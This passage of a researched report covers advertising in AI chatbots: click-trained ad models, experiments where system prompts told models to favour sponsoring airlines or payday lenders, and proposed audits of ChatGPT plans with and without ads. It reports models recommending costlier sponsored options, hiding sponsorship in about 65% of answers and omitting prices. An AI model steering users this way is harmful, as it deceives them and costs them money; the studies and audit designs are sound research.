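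Revenue fell by 55% when the team predicted clicks without looking at the answer surrounding the ad. The score did not measure whether that answer was correct or complete. Training discouraged large changes to the model, but only relative to the previous round's version, so small changes could add up. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding measures of trust and accuracy to the score.

The users in these simulations were language models too. In a small check, their clicks matched human judgments well above chance, but their click rate of 76% is far above the roughly 1% that ChatGPT's ads get. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model to respond to bids, but it doesn't show how much money this would make with real people. Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose another design in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*. Instead of training the model this way, the developer sells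 advertisers a boost to the parts of the model most associated with their brand.

### Telling a model to favor a sponsor

A company can put sponsors into the answer without an auction by asking the model to favor them. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking website. The system prompt asked the model to prioritize flights from three sponsoring airlines, picked at random for each trial. A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model chose between a sponsored flight that cost $1,200 to $1,500 and another that cost $500 to $699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and amount of reasoning.

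Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two other wordings of the system prompt made no significant difference.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of well-off users and 49% of poorer ones. Only eight models recommended it to poorer users more than half the time. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the users' social status, but the well-off users were mostly going to a concert, on vacation or to see friends, while the poorer ones had urgent problems at home or work. The models may have been responding partly to the emergencies.

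The researchers also told the models that the website would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% on a sponsored ticket. The models adjusted more consistently to what the user could afford than to the size of the commission. A host that wants the model to take commissions into account would probably have to train it to do so or give it firmer instructions.

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight anyway in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the setup. Across all the models, answers that mentioned the sponsored flight failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time and left out prices about 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, and Salvi and colleagues' book-selling models rarely lied either.

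In a third test, the system prompt named sponsors that help with homework, and the user asked for help with a math problem. Every model tried to solve the problem, and none withheld the solution to send the user to a sponsor. Several still recommended a sponsor, including Grok 4.1 Fast in 47% of answers, while the GPT models never did. This suggests that naming a sponsor in the system prompt doesn't by itself lead to incomplete answers. However, the models were instructed to promote sponsors only when doing so would benefit the user, and they weren't rewarded for clicks.

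The same condition did little to protect people who were short of money. When the sponsors were payday lenders, every model except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at least 60% of answers.

These results show that many models will follow a company's request at the user's expense, but not that any company has made such a request in a general-purpose assistant. All of the models predate GPT-6, and newer ones may behave differently. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated the flight experiment on twelve models, found that users could counter the sponsored recommendations with a short request for a table. A table presumably makes the cheaper flight easy to spot by putting the two prices side by side.

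### Comparing answers with and without ads

No published audit seems to have compared ChatGPT's answers on plans with and without ads, which could show whether advertising affects them. The closest is *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), which examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The audit did not compare plans, so its results can't link ChatGPT's stated preferences to ads.

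A comparison of plans could work like this:

1. Write a few hundred prompts on varied subjects, including some with no obvious link to shopping, such as raking a yard or learning fractions.
2. Send each prompt several times from new accounts on the Free plan and on Plus, in the same country and at the same time of day.
3. Have a scripted user accept every offer of more help and stop when there isn't one, with a limit of ten turns.
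4. Remove the ads from the transcripts, then have people who don't know which plan each one came from count the turns, follow-up offers and product names.

The test should repeat each prompt because *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that the recommended products often changed when the same question was asked again. It should also use the ChatGPT app or website rather than the developer API. For the same shopping question, the sources ChatGPT cited there and through the API overlapped by only 12% on average.

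If 20% of answers on Plus ended with an offer of more help and 25% did on the Free plan, detecting the difference would take about 1,100 answers per plan by the usual rule of thumb. A university team could afford to collect that many. Comparing product names might take more answers, because the names vary so much with the subject.

A difference would be harder to interpret because the plans don't always use the same models. OpenAI moves Free users to a smaller model when they reach a limit, and smaller models may make more offers. In the test without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered further help in 71% of answers, compared with 19% for GPT-5.3. If one in ten answers on the Free plan came from a model like GPT-5.4 mini and the rest from GPT-5.3, the share with an offer would rise from 19% to about 24%. An auditor could easily mistake that increase for an effect of ads. To separate these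 influences, Ji and colleagues recommend tracking each plan's capabilities, price and ads together, along with users who switch plans.

The setting that lets Free users turn ads off allows a better comparison. Researchers could open a batch of Free accounts and turn ads off for a random half, so that both groups are on the same plan. Ad-free accounts have a lower message limit, but keeping every account well below it should prevent it from affecting the answers.

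Even a careful comparison of answers with and without ads could miss an effect. If OpenAI uses revenue to choose between versions of ChatGPT but gives everyone the same version, users with and without ads will get the same answers. A subscriber might then see more product names because those names earn OpenAI money from users who see ads. OpenAI's March 2026 shopping update, which made product results more prominent, went to all users, including those who see no ads.

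To detect that kind of change, researchers would need to send the same prompts every month, keep the answers, and check whether ChatGPT's behavior shifted after OpenAI changed how it charges advertisers, such as when it introduced pay-per-click in May 2026. A shift could still have another cause, because new models arrive so often. OpenAI could answer the question more directly by publishing which measures it used to choose each version.
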